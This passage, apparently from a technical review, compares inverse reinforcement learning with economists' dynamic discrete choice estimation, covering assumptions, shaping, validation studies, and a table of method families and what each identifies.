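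The economic model also assumes that the bonuses are independent from one step to the next, which is wrong for a traveller with a lasting dislike of one road. Both fields usually fix the discount factor in advance. According to the review, economists can estimate it if the reward meets certain restrictions and agents have correct beliefs about the results of their actions. Most IRL methods also assume that these beliefs are correct, including methods that never estimate transition probabilities.

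Economists often deal with shaping by fixing the reward of one action in every state. The review describes a study of serialised fiction in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the value of giving up on a story to zero so that they could separate the immediate reward of reading an episode from the expected value of continuing the story. If the fixed value is wrong, the model can still fit the observed choices perfectly but predict the wrong behaviour in new circumstances.

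Economists also have a faster way to fit component weights. They estimate the action probabilities from the data and calculate each component's expected future total under those probabilities. They can then fit the weights without planning again for each new set of weights. The resulting weights are less precise because errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into them.

Some economics studies test a model against a real change in people's circumstances, which IRL studies rarely do. According to the review, Todd and Wolpin fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is strong evidence that the recovered reward transfers to new circumstances, though it doesn't show that every weight was right.

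### The main families side by side

In the table, "dynamics" means the transition probabilities or equations of motion, which the observer may have to estimate.

| Family | Data needed | Known dynamics? | Computation | Under noise | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching and margin methods | Demonstrations | Yes, for the planner | One plan per round | Often no single set of weights fits | A matching policy, or one of many sets of weights |
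| Maximum entropy and dynamic discrete choice | Demonstrations | Usually | Planning or sampling for each new set of weights | Handles inconsistent choices, but a wrong choice model biases the weights | Weights, if component totals vary independently; unrestricted rewards only up to shaping |
| Bayesian IRL | Demonstrations and a prior | Usually | High, from repeated sampling | As above, but reports uncertainty | A distribution, which follows the prior where data are lacking |
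| Residual fits | Near-optimal continuous trajectories | Yes, with derivatives | Very low | Poor, and more data may not help | Weight ratios, if the equations have full rank |
| Bilevel and likelihood fits | Continuous trajectories | Yes | High, with a plan for each candidate | Better than residual fits | Weight ratios, unless components have similar effects |
| Adversarial methods such as AIRL | Demonstrations and practice in the environment | No | High, since a policy trains too | Depends on the training run | Often only a good imitating policy |
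| Preference methods | Comparisons of trajectories | Not for summed reward; yes for regret | Low for trees, higher for networks | Some tolerate up to about 20% wrong labels | Rewards or advantages, depending on how people judge |
| Dividing known returns | Trajectories with returns | No | A regression or a trained network | Prediction errors become false rewards | Region rewards if visits vary enough; credit for steps depends on the rule |
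| Changing weights or goals | Many demonstrations | Usually | High | Can mistake noise or memory for new goals | Patterns in behaviour, but not a unique set of goals |
| Closeness to a demonstration | One or more demonstrations and the agent's own trajectories | No | Low to moderate | Little tested | A training signal, but no component weights |
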